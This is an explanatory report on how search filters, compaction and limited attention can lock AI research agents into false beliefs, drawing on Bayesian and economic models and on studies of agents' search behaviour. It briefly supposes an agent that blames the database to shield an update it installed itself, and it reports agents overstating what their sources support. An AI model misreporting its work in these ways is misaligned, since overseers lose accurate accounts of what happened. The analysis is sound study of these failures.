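# How limited attention and relevance filtering can lock in false beliefs in AI agents

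## How AI agents take in evidence, and what entrenchment means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a command. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. People use agents to research questions, repair software and write long reports with citations. In all of these jobs, the agent has access to far more material than it can take in, so the material has to be narrowed down. A relevance filter is any step that does this, such as a search query, a ranking, a choice of which page to open, a summary or a rule about what to store.

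An agent's existing beliefs partly determine what it treats as relevant, so a false belief could shape the search that ought to correct it. A belief here is the answer or probability that a system expresses or acts on, and the word does not imply consciousness. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models revise their views as they reason, uses the word in the same loose way.

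### From a question to a summary

Suppose an online shop's payments have been failing since Tuesday, and an agent has to find out why. It can search the company's logs, incident reports and code. It first guesses that the database is overloaded, but the real cause is an update to a payment library that shortened a time limit.

The agent starts by writing a query. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research agents, treats the query as a product of the agent's plan, its current sub-goal and the evidence it has gathered. A guess can enter through any of these. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared, for several models answering hard questions from a fixed collection of documents. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share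 passed 60% in later rounds. The problem looks milder in *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of 14.44 million logged search requests, which found that many of the new words in agents' queries do occur in documents retrieved earlier. Both findings can be true, because an agent may take an error code from a log but rely on its own reasoning when it decides to use that code to look for more database trouble.

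A retriever then ranks documents against the query. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, describe one such system in detail. An embedding model turns every passage of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the query, and the system keeps the 300 closest passages. At this step the query includes any text that the agent wrote in the same turn, so a stray "this looks like the database" becomes part of what the passages have to match. A second model scores the 300 more finely:

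score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the i-th token of the query and vⱼ is the j-th token of the passage. The system finds the best match in the passage for each query token and adds up the match scores to get the passage's score. It keeps ten passages, normally from ten different documents. It then cuts each passage into about twenty overlapping segments and shows the agent only the best one, which is roughly a tenth of the passage. The agent can ask for more of the text around a segment.

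This calculation doesn't measure whether a passage is true or which side it takes. A report headed "database healthy throughout payment failures" would probably score about as well as one that identifies the database as the cause, because both are about the query's subject. Text about other subjects scores badly, including text about the payment library, which this agent treats as a separate subject.

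Repeated searches bring in less and less new evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, analysed 26,482 recorded runs of a research agent that received ten results per search. Successive queries were close in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.237 for queries from unrelated runs. All ten results were new in the first search, but an average of 7.6 were new in the second and 3.9 from the eighth onward. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of whether agents can find the papers that inspire new research, found that about half of the right papers did not appear in any search results. The first query returned about two-thirds of the right papers that the agents did see. The agents' final rankings also omitted many of the papers they had found.

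An agent next chooses which documents to open. If it reads only the search snippet, it misses any caveat that appears further down the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often agents opened the documents they cited. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of its 496 cited documents and worked almost entirely from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458.

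Lack of access to the full text of sources was only part of the problem. The same researchers scored how far each report's claims outran its sources, on a scale from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. Sonnet 5's reports averaged 2.54. Giving the model the full text of its cited documents lowered the average only to 2.38, while instructing it to match claims to evidence, without the full text, lowered it to 2.23. Doing both lowered it to 1.78.

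Whatever gets through enters the context window, the text that a language model can take into account at one time. Some windows now hold a million tokens, but a model may not use a document even when it fits. According to Anthropic, every added token uses up some of the model's limited capacity, and recall of any particular detail gets worse as the window fills. This is partly because the architecture relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. *LiveBrowseComp* also measured how often models used evidence for the right answer after a search had returned it. Depending on the model, that evidence appeared in the reasoning or the final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, though this count misses any influence that left no trace in the text.

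On long jobs, the agent must also compact its working history, replacing it with a summary so that it can continue. In *Context engineering*, a worked demonstration for Anthropic's developers, Isabella He (2026) had an agent read eight review documents totalling about 329,000 tokens, which compaction reduced to 2,783. The summary kept all three headline facts that she checked but none of the three figures from appendix tables. She had picked those figures because they were likely to be lost, so the result illustrates the process but does not measure how often compaction loses details. The agent could still have reopened any document, but it ran two keyword searches and wrote its final comparison without doing so.

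The default instruction for such a summary is to write down anything that would help the model continue. The model judges what would help from its current view of the problem, so an agent looking for a database fault has little reason to keep a line about Tuesday's library update. Anthropic's guide warns of losing "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". Agents can also write notes to outside storage and read them in a later session, and they choose what to store in the same way.

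An agent can therefore fail in three ways to respond to counter-evidence, which is information that supports an answer other than the one it currently favours. The agent may not find the evidence because the query or the ranking left it out. It may not read the evidence because it never opened the page or because a summary dropped the passage. Or it may read the evidence and not change its answer. The final answer can look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For example, a better search engine doesn't help an agent that reads counter-evidence and disregards it.

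### Why an agent has to filter

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon criticized traditional theory's "economic man", who knows nearly everything relevant and can calculate his best option. Simon wanted a standard of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have, which he later called bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats his example of chess, where exact calculation would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means looking through the options until one is good enough and then stopping. By 1971 he was applying the idea to information, writing that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" in an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*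 (2015).

AI agents can't read everything either. The largest collection in the CORE tests has 553 million documents, and a million-token context window could not hold even one token from each. Agents also satisfice. In CORE, the model decides when it has enough evidence to answer. So filtering is not a sign of bias. Even if an agent could read everything, doing so would be irrational once the reading took more effort than the answer was worth. Filtering becomes a problem if the filter, or the agent's standard for "good enough", favours the answer the agent already has.

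### What evidence should do to a belief

Bayes' rule gives the standard for how far evidence should move a belief. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Say the agent considers only two causes, the database and the library, and gives odds of 4 to 1 on the database, or 80%. It then reads in an incident report that an engineer moved payments to a spare database on Wednesday and the failures continued. Suppose the chance of that is 10% if the database is at fault and 80% if the library is. The likelihood ratio is then 1/8, which lowers the odds from 4 to 1/2 and the agent's belief in the database theory from 80% to 33%.

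If the agent never finds the report, or leaves it unopened, the belief stays at 80%. If it reads the report but decides that someone probably set up the spare wrongly, it might use a ratio of 1/2 and end at 67%. That could be right, because some reports are unreliable. Discounting becomes a fault when the agent discounts unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence of the same quality.

An agent can also become overconfident by misjudging evidence that supports its theory. Suppose it searches for "database timeout" and finds twenty matching log lines. A busy shop's logs contain such lines even when the database is working properly. If the search had a 95% chance of finding them with a faulty database and a 90% chance without one, the odds that the database is faulty should rise only from 4:1 to about 4.2:1. An agent that reads every line but ignores how it searched, and treats the lines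 as three times likelier under its own theory, raises the odds to 12:1, or 92%.

Bayes' rule also implies the martingale property, that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals its present one, so nobody can predict from the present belief alone which way it will move on average. Just before the agent opens the report on the spare database, its belief is at 80%. It sees a 24% chance that the failures went on, which would lower its belief to 33%, and a 76% chance that they stopped, which would raise it to 95%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is again 80%. The agent can expect to find support for its view, but the possible drop is enough larger than the possible rise to offset its lower probability.

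### Entrenchment and its neighbours

Belief entrenchment is a systematic tendency to update towards what one already believes, regardless of the evidence. He et al. treat it as a violation of the martingale property and base a score on that idea. Because entrenchment is a pattern across many cases, a single move from 80% to 95% confidence doesn't show it; the evidence may have justified that move. A hundred diagnoses in which confident guesses kept getting more confident, on tests that could have gone either way, would suggest entrenchment.

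A belief can be stable without being entrenched. If the failures had stopped on the spare database and three more tests had supported the same conclusion, the agent might have stayed close to 99% confident for the rest of the day. Its belief would have been well supported, and strong enough counter-evidence would still have lowered its confidence.

An agent is locked in when it keeps a false belief because the belief itself leads it to avoid or discount the evidence that would correct it. Lock-in and entrenchment can each occur without the other. An agent that searches only the database logs, weighs what it finds correctly, and stays at 80% indefinitely is stuck with a false answer, but its belief never drifts upward, so a test based on the martingale property finds nothing wrong. An agent whose first guess happened to be right can be entrenched without being locked in. If nobody had written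 the incident report, or any other record that pointed to the library, the false belief would persist for lack of evidence, which is neither lock-in nor entrenchment.

Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or recalling evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. The shop's agent shows this bias if it writes only database queries, opens only the reports that mention the database, and keeps only the supporting lines in its summary.

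In motivated reasoning, the reasoner has a stake in the conclusion, and its reasoning is shaped by what it gains from that conclusion, apart from whether it is true. Suppose the agent itself installed the library update, and its training rewarded it when its work passed review. Blaming the database would then protect its own work. The record of the run could look the same as in plain confirmation bias, with the same queries and the same unopened report. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change only the stake, for instance by editing the record so that somebody else installed the update. Re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after an edit like this, is called resampling. It is disputed whether anything in a language model should be called a motive.

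Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt or flatter the user's views at the expense of accuracy. If the engineer on duty opens the conversation with "pretty sure it's the database", the database becomes a seeded hypothesis, a candidate answer that a user or experimenter gives the agent before it begins to search. The remark is also evidence, since engineers know their own systems, so it is reasonable for the agent to favour the database somewhat. The agent would be sycophantic if it dropped a correct finding about the library because the engineer repeated the opinion with no new facts.

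"Epistemic entrenchment" in belief-revision logic, the formal study of how to change a set of beliefs without contradiction, differs from entrenchment as this report uses the word. It is a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly a reasoner gives them up, and it doesn't imply error or drift. Basic arithmetic, for example, rightly ranks high for most people.

Two questions remain about agents that have to filter evidence. The first is whether filtering under limited attention entrenches their beliefs even when they have nothing to gain from a particular answer. The second is whether, when a false belief persists, the process is like human motivated reasoning or only has the same observable effects.

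## Formal models of how selective attention preserves a false belief

Economists have worked on the first of these questions for decades, mostly with people in mind. They build simple mathematical models of a reasoner who collects evidence over time but can notice, read or remember only some of it. The reasoners in this section want only to be right (the next section covers models that add a preference for one belief). Even so, each reasoner can keep a false belief, and some become more confident in it as evidence comes in.

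### Ten documents and one query

Suppose an agent has to choose between two hypotheses, A and B. A is false, but the agent gives it a probability of 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3). Ten independent documents bear on the question. Four favour A and six favour B, each by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1.

An agent that reads all ten doubles its odds on A four times and halves them six times. This divides the odds by 4, from 2.33 to 0.58, so the probability of A falls to about 0.37 and the agent now leans towards B.

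Suppose that the agent searches with a query phrased around A and gets back three of the documents that favour A. If it treats them as random draws, it multiplies its odds on A by 8, and its belief in A rises to about 0.95. A second agent runs the same search but knows that this query would have returned three pro-A documents whichever hypothesis was true. For this agent, the search result as a whole has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its belief stays at 0.7.

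The second agent's assumption is reasonable for a large collection, where a search can find a few documents supporting almost any popular theory. It is a little too strong for a pool of exactly ten. If each document has a two-in-three chance of favouring the true hypothesis, the pool contains at least three pro-A documents 99.7% of the time when A is true and 70% of the time when B is. Finding three should therefore raise the agent's belief in A slightly, to about 0.77.

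Both agents keep the false belief, and neither has read anything in favour of B. Only the first agent is entrenched, because its confidence in the false belief rises after every query of this kind and is now much higher. The second agent has only stopped learning. Selection alone is enough to stop learning, but confidence grows systematically only if the agent also fails to correct for the selection.

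If the overconfident agent reads the other seven documents, one for A and six for B, its odds fall by a factor of 32 and it ends at 0.37, the same as the thorough reader, so the order of reading does no harm in itself. But an agent at 0.95 has less reason to keep reading than an agent at 0.7. It might also reword its query, get the same three documents again and count them as new, which would raise its confidence above 0.99. Chen and colleagues found that such repeats are common in practice.

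### Misread evidence

The agent in this example correctly understood each document it opened. Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) instead models a reasoner that receives all the evidence but misreads some of it. The reasoner starts out undecided between hypotheses A and B, then receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability t, where t is more than one half. It always correctly reads a signal that agrees with the hypothesis it currently favours, but it misreads a conflicting signal as support with probability q. The reasoner doesn't know that it does this, and it applies Bayes' rule to the signals as it perceived them.

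A short derivation shows when misreading can sustain a false belief. Say B is true, but the reasoner has come to favour A. A share 1 − t of the signals favour A by chance, and the reasoner reads these correctly. The remaining share t favour B, and the reasoner misreads a fraction q of them. It therefore perceives support for A with probability:

(1 − t) + qt

If this is more than one half, the reasoner perceives more support for A than for B, and on average the false belief gets stronger. Rearranging gives the condition:

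q > 1 − 1/(2t)

The threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or one sixth, for signals that are right 60% of the time. It rises to one quarter for signals that are right two times in three, as the ten documents are, and to 0.44 for signals that are right 90% of the time.

Below the threshold, the evidence always pulls a mistaken reasoner back to even odds sooner or later, and in the long run it becomes nearly certain of the truth. Above the threshold, it may never come back. Its confidence in the false hypothesis then climbs towards certainty, however many signals arrive. Rabin and Schrag calculated how often this happens. Their results for t = 0.6 are:

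| Chance of misreading a conflicting signal (q) | Ends certain of the false hypothesis, starting undecided | Ends certain of it, starting with a 60% belief in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 18% | 32% |
| 1/3 | 26% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 34% | 72% |
| 3/4 | 38% | 89% |

The middle column can't go above 40% because even a reasoner that misreads every conflicting signal only keeps the hypothesis its first signal suggested, and that signal is wrong 40% of the time. The right-hand column is closer to the case of an agent that starts with a seeded hypothesis, and there a fairly mild initial error makes a large difference. For any q above zero, the chance of keeping a false starting belief approaches 100% as t approaches one half, so adding more documents does not solve the problem if each one is nearly uninformative.

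A reasoner like this can be wrong even when its tally looks balanced. Suppose t is 0.75, q is 0.95, and the reasoner thinks it has seen four signals for A and three for B. It puts the odds at 3 to 1 for A. Rabin and Schrag show that an observer who knew about the bias, but not the order of the signals, would put them at 0.63 to 1 and so favour B. The apparent support for A is nearly worthless because the reasoner would have seen it either way, while the reasoner sees signals for B only if they are real. This situation has a probability of only about half a percent. But with 50 signals, t = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the reasoner has a 27% chance of ending up favouring a hypothesis that the observer would consider probably false. A reasoner that has only just changed its mind tends instead to be underconfident, since until recently it was misreading the evidence for its new view.

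Rabin and Schrag add that the results would be similar if the reasoner overlooked conflicting signals instead of misreading them. A reasoner that favours A and overlooks a fraction q of the signals for B perceives signals for A at a rate of 1 − t and signals for B at a rate of (1 − q)t. The false belief grows if q is greater than 2 − 1/t. This is twice the threshold for misreading, because a misread signal takes one point from B and gives one to A, whereas an overlooked signal only takes the point from B. With documents like the ten in the example, an agent would have to miss half of the counter-evidence, or misread a quarter of it, before a false belief began to grow. The same arithmetic applies to counter-evidence that the agent never finds, as long as the agent doesn't realize that anything is missing.

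Some reasoners stop paying attention once they are convinced. Rabin and Schrag treat this as a separate phenomenon because it is compatible with Bayesian reasoning. They describe an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started watching at a severe blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with over half of those who started at a light blur, although the final image was equally sharp for everyone. Guessing early from poor evidence seems to have made it harder for people to use better evidence, but the result can be explained without assuming that they took the sharper image as support for their guess.

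One of the errors that Rabin and Schrag describe is especially easy to imagine in an agent that keeps notes. A teacher can reasonably interpret an unclear exam answer in light of what the student already seems to know, but it is a mistake to then treat the grade as further evidence about the student. Similarly, an agent that suspects the shop's database may reasonably read an ambiguous log line as database trouble. If it then writes "logs confirm database trouble" in its notes and later treats the note as independent support, it has counted its suspicion twice.

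The model's main limit is that Rabin and Schrag assume the bias without explaining why a reasoner would misread evidence. They work out what follows from a given q, which they hold fixed however confident the reasoner becomes.

### Details that nobody writes down

Schwartzstein (2009), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, removed the misreading and let the reasoner's beliefs determine what it records. The reasoner forecasts an outcome from two factors. It always records the first, but records the second only if it thinks that factor is likely enough to matter. The threshold is higher when the reasoner is busier. The reasoner can't later recall anything it didn't record.

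His example is a student learning to predict whether people will be friendly. Everyone is friendly during recreation and unfriendly at work, but the student notices only whether someone is a professor and pays no attention to the setting. He meets professors at work 71% of the time and other people at work 38% of the time. He therefore comes to expect 29% of professors and 62% of other people to be friendly, and concludes that professors are unfriendly, even though each of his records is accurate. Selective attention can thus create a false belief as well as preserve one. The shop's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it recorded database load but not the version of the payment library, and the new version happened to run mostly on the busiest servers.

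Schwartzstein proved that the reasoner eventually settles into either always recording the second factor or never recording it. If its initial suspicion that the factor matters is below the threshold, it never starts recording the factor and never revises that suspicion, because it treats each blank in its records as just another value. With only blanks, it sees no variation in the factor and so no sign that the factor matters. A more sophisticated reasoner would notice that the outcomes vary more than its records can explain and would suspect that something was missing.

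The false belief is less likely to persist if the reasoner's workload varies at random. When the workload is light, the reasoner records the second factor, and over time it learns that the factor matters. How fast it learns depends on how hard the outcomes are to explain without that factor, which is different from how wrong its forecasts are. A reasoner can therefore make large errors for a long time before it learns to attend to the factor.

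*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) applied the idea to seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers neglected the size of the pods they planted, even though it affected their yields. They had plenty of experience, but more experience doesn't help people learn about a factor they don't track.

### Errors that survive full access to the data

Keeping all the data may not be enough to correct a false belief. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) models a reasoner that can look up any past data with no effort and attend to it with almost none. The reasoner still looks up only what its current theory implies would be useful for its decisions. It gives up the theory if the data it notices become overwhelmingly more likely under a better explanation. If that never happens, the error is "attentionally stable".

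The main example is a patient who takes a cold medicine that doesn't work. Say she recovers quickly from half of her colds, with or without it, but is certain that she never recovers quickly without it. She therefore monitors only the colds she treats, finds that half of them clear up quickly, and gives the medicine all the credit. Her untreated colds would show her mistake, but she doesn't check them because she thinks she already knows what she would find. Another patient, whose error is milder, is unsure whether the rate without medicine is one in eight or one in four. She has a reason to check, and she finds a rate of one half, which fits neither guess. In this model, errors that people are certain of tend to last longer than errors they are unsure about.

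The second patient discovers her mistake because the data she considers relevant turn out to contradict her theory, which Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call incidental learning. Whether this happens depends on the task as well as the error. They discuss a bagel seller, a trained economist whose accounts Steven Levitt studied. If the seller has to report profits, he will find out if he is wrong about how many bagels he sells at his usual price, because his totals won't match his expectations, but he won't find out if he is wrong about how many he would sell at a higher price. Levitt found from the seller's own data that the seller chose sensible quantities but poor prices.

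This suggests that an AI agent is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis if it has to fix the problem than if it only has to report the cause. An agent that blames the database and adds capacity has to check whether the payment failures stop, which an agent that only reports the cause doesn't have to do. If the failures continue, the check gives the agent evidence against its theory.

Several other results are less obvious:

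- Theories that leave out a factor are more stable than theories that include too many, since a reasoner checks the factors in its theory and ignores the rest.
- True information can prolong an error by removing a reason to look at the data. In an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and colleagues, some participants learned key facts about a repeated prediction problem in advance. They were less likely to use later feedback to correct a common statistical mistake than participants who had to learn those facts from experience.
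- Delegation has a hidden cost. Someone who asks others to answer a narrow set of questions may never find out that they were the wrong questions. An agent that sends out a helper with the question "which database queries timed out?" is in this position.

The reasoner in these results gives the truth a probability of exactly zero. If it gave the truth even a tiny probability, it would eventually notice its mistake, because the model also assumes that it attends fully to anything that might ever prove useful. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues accept that this is extreme, and treat the two assumptions together as a simplified picture of someone who neglects a possibility and for whom attention takes a little effort.

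### Small memories and costly attention

A reasoner can also look biased when it is making the best use of a limited resource. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) models a reasoner with limited memory. The reasoner receives a long series of signals about which of two hypotheses, A or B, is true. It can't store the signals and has only a fixed number of memory states, N, which are like positions on a scale from "surely B" to "surely A". After each signal it may move to another position, and at some unpredictable time it has to choose an answer.

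A 2003 draft of Wilson's paper sets out the best strategy when the reasoner expects many signals and N is at least three. It moves one step up or down after each signal until it reaches one end of the scale. There it ignores nearly all new evidence, whichever way that evidence points. It wants to be at an end position when the time comes to answer, because those positions are the most informative. But it shouldn't stay there forever, since a position that it never leaves would reflect only the first run of signals. The best compromise is to leave very rarely. If each signal is right with probability t, the chance of a correct final answer approaches:

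1 / (1 + ((1 − t)/t)^(N − 1))

With t = 0.6, this is 69% for three positions and about 84% for five. If the reasoner with five positions stayed at the first end it reached, it would be right only 69% of the time. Its accuracy stays below 100% even with unlimited evidence.

Wilson's reasoner can stop responding to evidence for long stretches, so over a short period it looks stubborn. Suppose two such reasoners have four positions each, with one starting at position 2 and the other at position 3, and both receive one signal for the low end followed by two for the high end. The first drops to position 1 and most likely stays there, while the second drops to 2 and then climbs to 4, the opposite end. Yet the probability that each assigns to a position matches how often that position is right, and with three positions and t = 0.6 it never exceeds 69%.

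Later models changed the assumptions about how memory works. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2022), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, limited the complexity of memory and found that the bias in average beliefs keeps fluctuating and never disappears. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Learning, Limited Memory, and Stochastic Choice*, studied a reasoner that recalls a random selection of its experiences, then extended the model so that recalling an experience makes it easier to recall again.

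Rational inattention starts from the cost of taking information in. In Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, a person's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries a fixed amount of data. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review the theory that grew out of this. In its usual form, the reasoner chooses what to learn in order to maximize

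expected payoff − λ × I

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoner expects its uncertainty to fall, and λ is the price of attention. It uses Bayes' rule on whatever it learns. It pays more attention where it is more uncertain, and if its initial belief is strong enough, it may consider only one option and learn nothing at all.

Suppose a reasoner must choose between two hypotheses, A and B, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. The theory implies that it investigates until its odds on one of them reach e^(1/λ). Suppose also that investigating takes enough effort to make those odds 4 to 1, or 80%. A reasoner that starts out 85% sure of A then does not investigate. One that starts out 70% sure does, and it ends up 80% sure of A five times in six and 20% sure one time in six, which averages to 70%. If A is false, it still ends up 80% sure of A in 56% of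 cases.

That is a high error rate for a reasoner that does everything right. But this isn't entrenchment, because the average stays at 0.7. The reasoner at 0.85 is a purer case of lock-in. If A is false, it stays wrong because its belief makes the evidence seem not worth the attention required, and given that requirement it is behaving rationally. Unlike the cold-medicine patient, who judges the value of looking from a theory that rules out the truth, this reasoner judges that value correctly given its initial uncertainty.

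A more recent paper, *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026), models a reasoner that has every relevant fact but can combine only a few at once. The paper's example is an investor who must decide when to realize a capital gain. Five facts about his income and the tax rules imply that he should wait a year, which would reduce his total cost from $160,000 to $155,000. But he might notice only that the ordinary tax rate on the gain is the same in both years, conclude that timing doesn't matter and sell now. If a reasoner accepts conclusions that fit well enough, and if striking facts come to mind more easily, its first interpretation tends to stick. Akerlof and colleagues compare this to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Such a reasoner could read and understand counter-evidence and still not change its mind, because it never combines that evidence with the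 other facts.

### Which assumptions carry over to language models

The assumption that beliefs steer selection applies almost literally to an AI agent, whose queries and summaries leave a record that researchers can inspect. Whether an agent is more like Schwartzstein's forgetful reasoner or the cold-medicine patient depends on how its developers set it up. It is more like the forgetful reasoner if compaction drops a detail and the source is no longer available, and more like the patient if the source is still available but the agent sees no reason to look. The agent in Isabella He's demonstration was more like the patient, since it never reopened its documents.

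It is less clear whether language models correct for their own filters. A model may be able to explain that a one-sided query returns one-sided results, yet not lower its confidence accordingly. An experimenter could test this by giving a model the same three documents twice, described once as a random sample and once as the results of a query phrased around A. A model that reports the same confidence both times behaves like the agent at 0.95. An experimenter could also estimate a version of Rabin and Schrag's q by showing a model the same ambiguous document after leading it towards different hypotheses. This q is unlikely to be a single constant, since a model's reading of a document probably depends on wording and context as well as on its current belief.

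Two other assumptions in these models fit AI agents badly. Most of the models treat signals as independent, but documents on the web often copy one another. A reader who counts the copies as separate evidence becomes overconfident, even without a bias towards its own view. Many of the results also assume an unlimited number of signals, while an agent may stop after a few dozen searches. For a single run, the short-term results matter more, including Wilson's finding that early signals carry too much weight over short sequences. A false belief from one run carries over to a new session only if the agent reads it back from stored notes or the user supplies it again.

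Exact certainty is only an analogy for a language model's beliefs, because the model gives at least a small probability to almost any continuation of a text and so hardly ever rules out an answer completely. This may make little difference in practice, since an agent that never thinks of the payment library is no more likely to investigate it than one that is sure the library is fine.

The optimizing models are also analogies. Wilson and Sims derive their reasoners' behaviour from the best possible use of scarce memory or attention, which training does not necessarily produce. AI agents do face real limits, since developers pay for every token and often cap the number of searches. But the "attention" inside a language model is a calculation that relates tokens to one another, not the limited resource that economists study. A language model also has no obvious counterpart to the handful of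 facts that a person can hold in mind, since it processes its whole context window together. Researchers can still test these theories' predictions without accepting their explanation. For instance, rational inattention implies that an agent with a stronger initial belief will search less before it answers, which they can check using recorded runs.

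## Limited resources or motives: what would tell them apart

None of the reasoners described so far has a motive to reach a particular answer. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether such a motive is needed to explain why people keep false beliefs. The question matters for AI agents because the remedies differ. More searches or a larger memory should help an agent that missed the evidence because its resources were limited, but they may do nothing for an agent that gains from the wrong answer.

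### The case for motives

For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student read about two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing. By the end, the two groups' views were further apart than before, although everyone had read the same material.

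Later experiments narrowed this result. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found that people judged essays in a biased way and reported that their own attitudes had become more extreme. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that people only occasionally move from a moderate view to a more extreme one after seeing mixed evidence.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explained how a motive could produce such results. She defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. People with an accuracy goal use the methods they consider best for finding the right answer, while people with a directional goal search their memories for facts and rules that support the answer they want. People with a directional goal still need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the unwelcome conclusion if they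 can't build one. They don't notice that the goal guided their search. For example, a student who hopes to do well may recall more successes than failures and feel objective because each memory is accurate.

Critics had already objected in the 1970s that prior beliefs could explain all of this. A student who is sure that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to suspect a study that finds otherwise, whatever she wishes were true. Kunda accepted that prior beliefs could explain the capital punishment result. She also pointed out that Lord and colleagues gave the students criticisms of each study. Before the students saw any criticisms, a single study moved all of them towards its conclusion.

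Kunda's own experiment on caffeine is harder to explain by prior beliefs. People read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as mild. If men and women started with similar beliefs about caffeine, as she presumed, the difference came from what the heavy consumers stood to lose.

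### When holding on is reasonable

Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, accepts that people polarize but denies that they must be unreasonable. People in these experiments examine unwelcome evidence more closely, and many of the faults they find are real. Kelly imagines two listeners who reject an argument that humans have immortal souls. One reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, and he is a dogmatist. The other looks harder because he doubts the conclusion, and he finds a real mistake. He has as good a reason to reject the argument as a believer in souls who found the same mistake.

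Doubt also leads people to look for other explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A believer in deterrence accepts that as the explanation, while a doubter looks for another cause and may find a plausible one. Kelly's main premise is that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person knows about. If so, the doubter should treat the difference in murders as weaker evidence for deterrence than the believer does, and each may be responding correctly to the explanations they have in mind.

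This seems to make a belief depend on the order in which evidence arrived. Kelly replies that the order affects which alternatives a person thinks of, and that these alternatives are, broadly speaking, part of the person's evidence. But he concedes that extra scrutiny of one side leaves a person with a skewed sample of faults and alternatives, and that anyone who knows this ought to be less confident in the beliefs that benefited. His defence therefore covers only people who don't know they scrutinise one side more. By the same standard, the agent whose confidence rose to 0.95 after reading three one-sided documents was reasonable only if it couldn't have known how its query had selected them.

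Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in 2014 that two people can follow Bayes' rule exactly, see the same evidence and still end up disagreeing more. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated their experiment in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025). A patient has one of four invented diseases, two "allozedic" (AL1 and AL2) and two "hypozedic" (HY1 and HY2). A test indicates the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Two tests come back, one indicating AL1 and the other HY1. If the patient has AL1 or HY1, one test was right and the other wrong, and the probability of these results is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. If the patient has AL2 or HY2, both tests were wrong, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

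Suppose the base rates are 4.5% for AL1, 30.5% for AL2, 39.5% for HY1 and 25.5% for HY2. A doctor starts 35% confident that the disease is allozedic. Most of that 35% belongs to AL2, which the tests count against, so her confidence falls to 17%. A doctor in a region where the two types have swapped base rates starts at 65% and rises to 83%, and neither doctor has made a mistake.

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, objects that polarization is troubling because people can predict it, and that this example leaves that out. Neither doctor could have predicted which way the tests would shift her opinion. But someone who spends an hour searching the web for the causes of a puzzling lump can expect to end up more worried. This predictable shift violates the martingale property, so it can't be rational under any standard Bayesian model.

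Dorst's own explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that a person can reasonably be unsure how to interpret. One example is a puzzle that asks whether any word fits P_A_ET. A solver who thinks of "planet" is certain of the answer, but one who thinks of nothing doesn't know how much that failure shows. Suppose half of such puzzles have a solution, and she finds half of the solutions that exist. She then succeeds a quarter of the time and becomes 100% confident that there is a solution. After a failure, Bayes' rule would lower her confidence from 50% to 33%, which keeps her average confidence at 50%. If she is unsure how to interpret the failure and drops only to 45%, the average rises to 59%. Each puzzle can be expected to improve her accuracy, yet after hundreds of them she will be confident that well over half have solutions. Dorst thinks that faults in an opponent's argument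 are like hidden words because they are easy to recognize once found, and that people look for them mainly on the other side.

The weak point is the premise that a rational person can remain unsure what the evidence supports. A solver who has kept track of her results knows that a failure should move her confidence to 33%, and the drift disappears once she acts on that knowledge. Like Kelly's defence, this one gets weaker as reasoners learn about their own habits.

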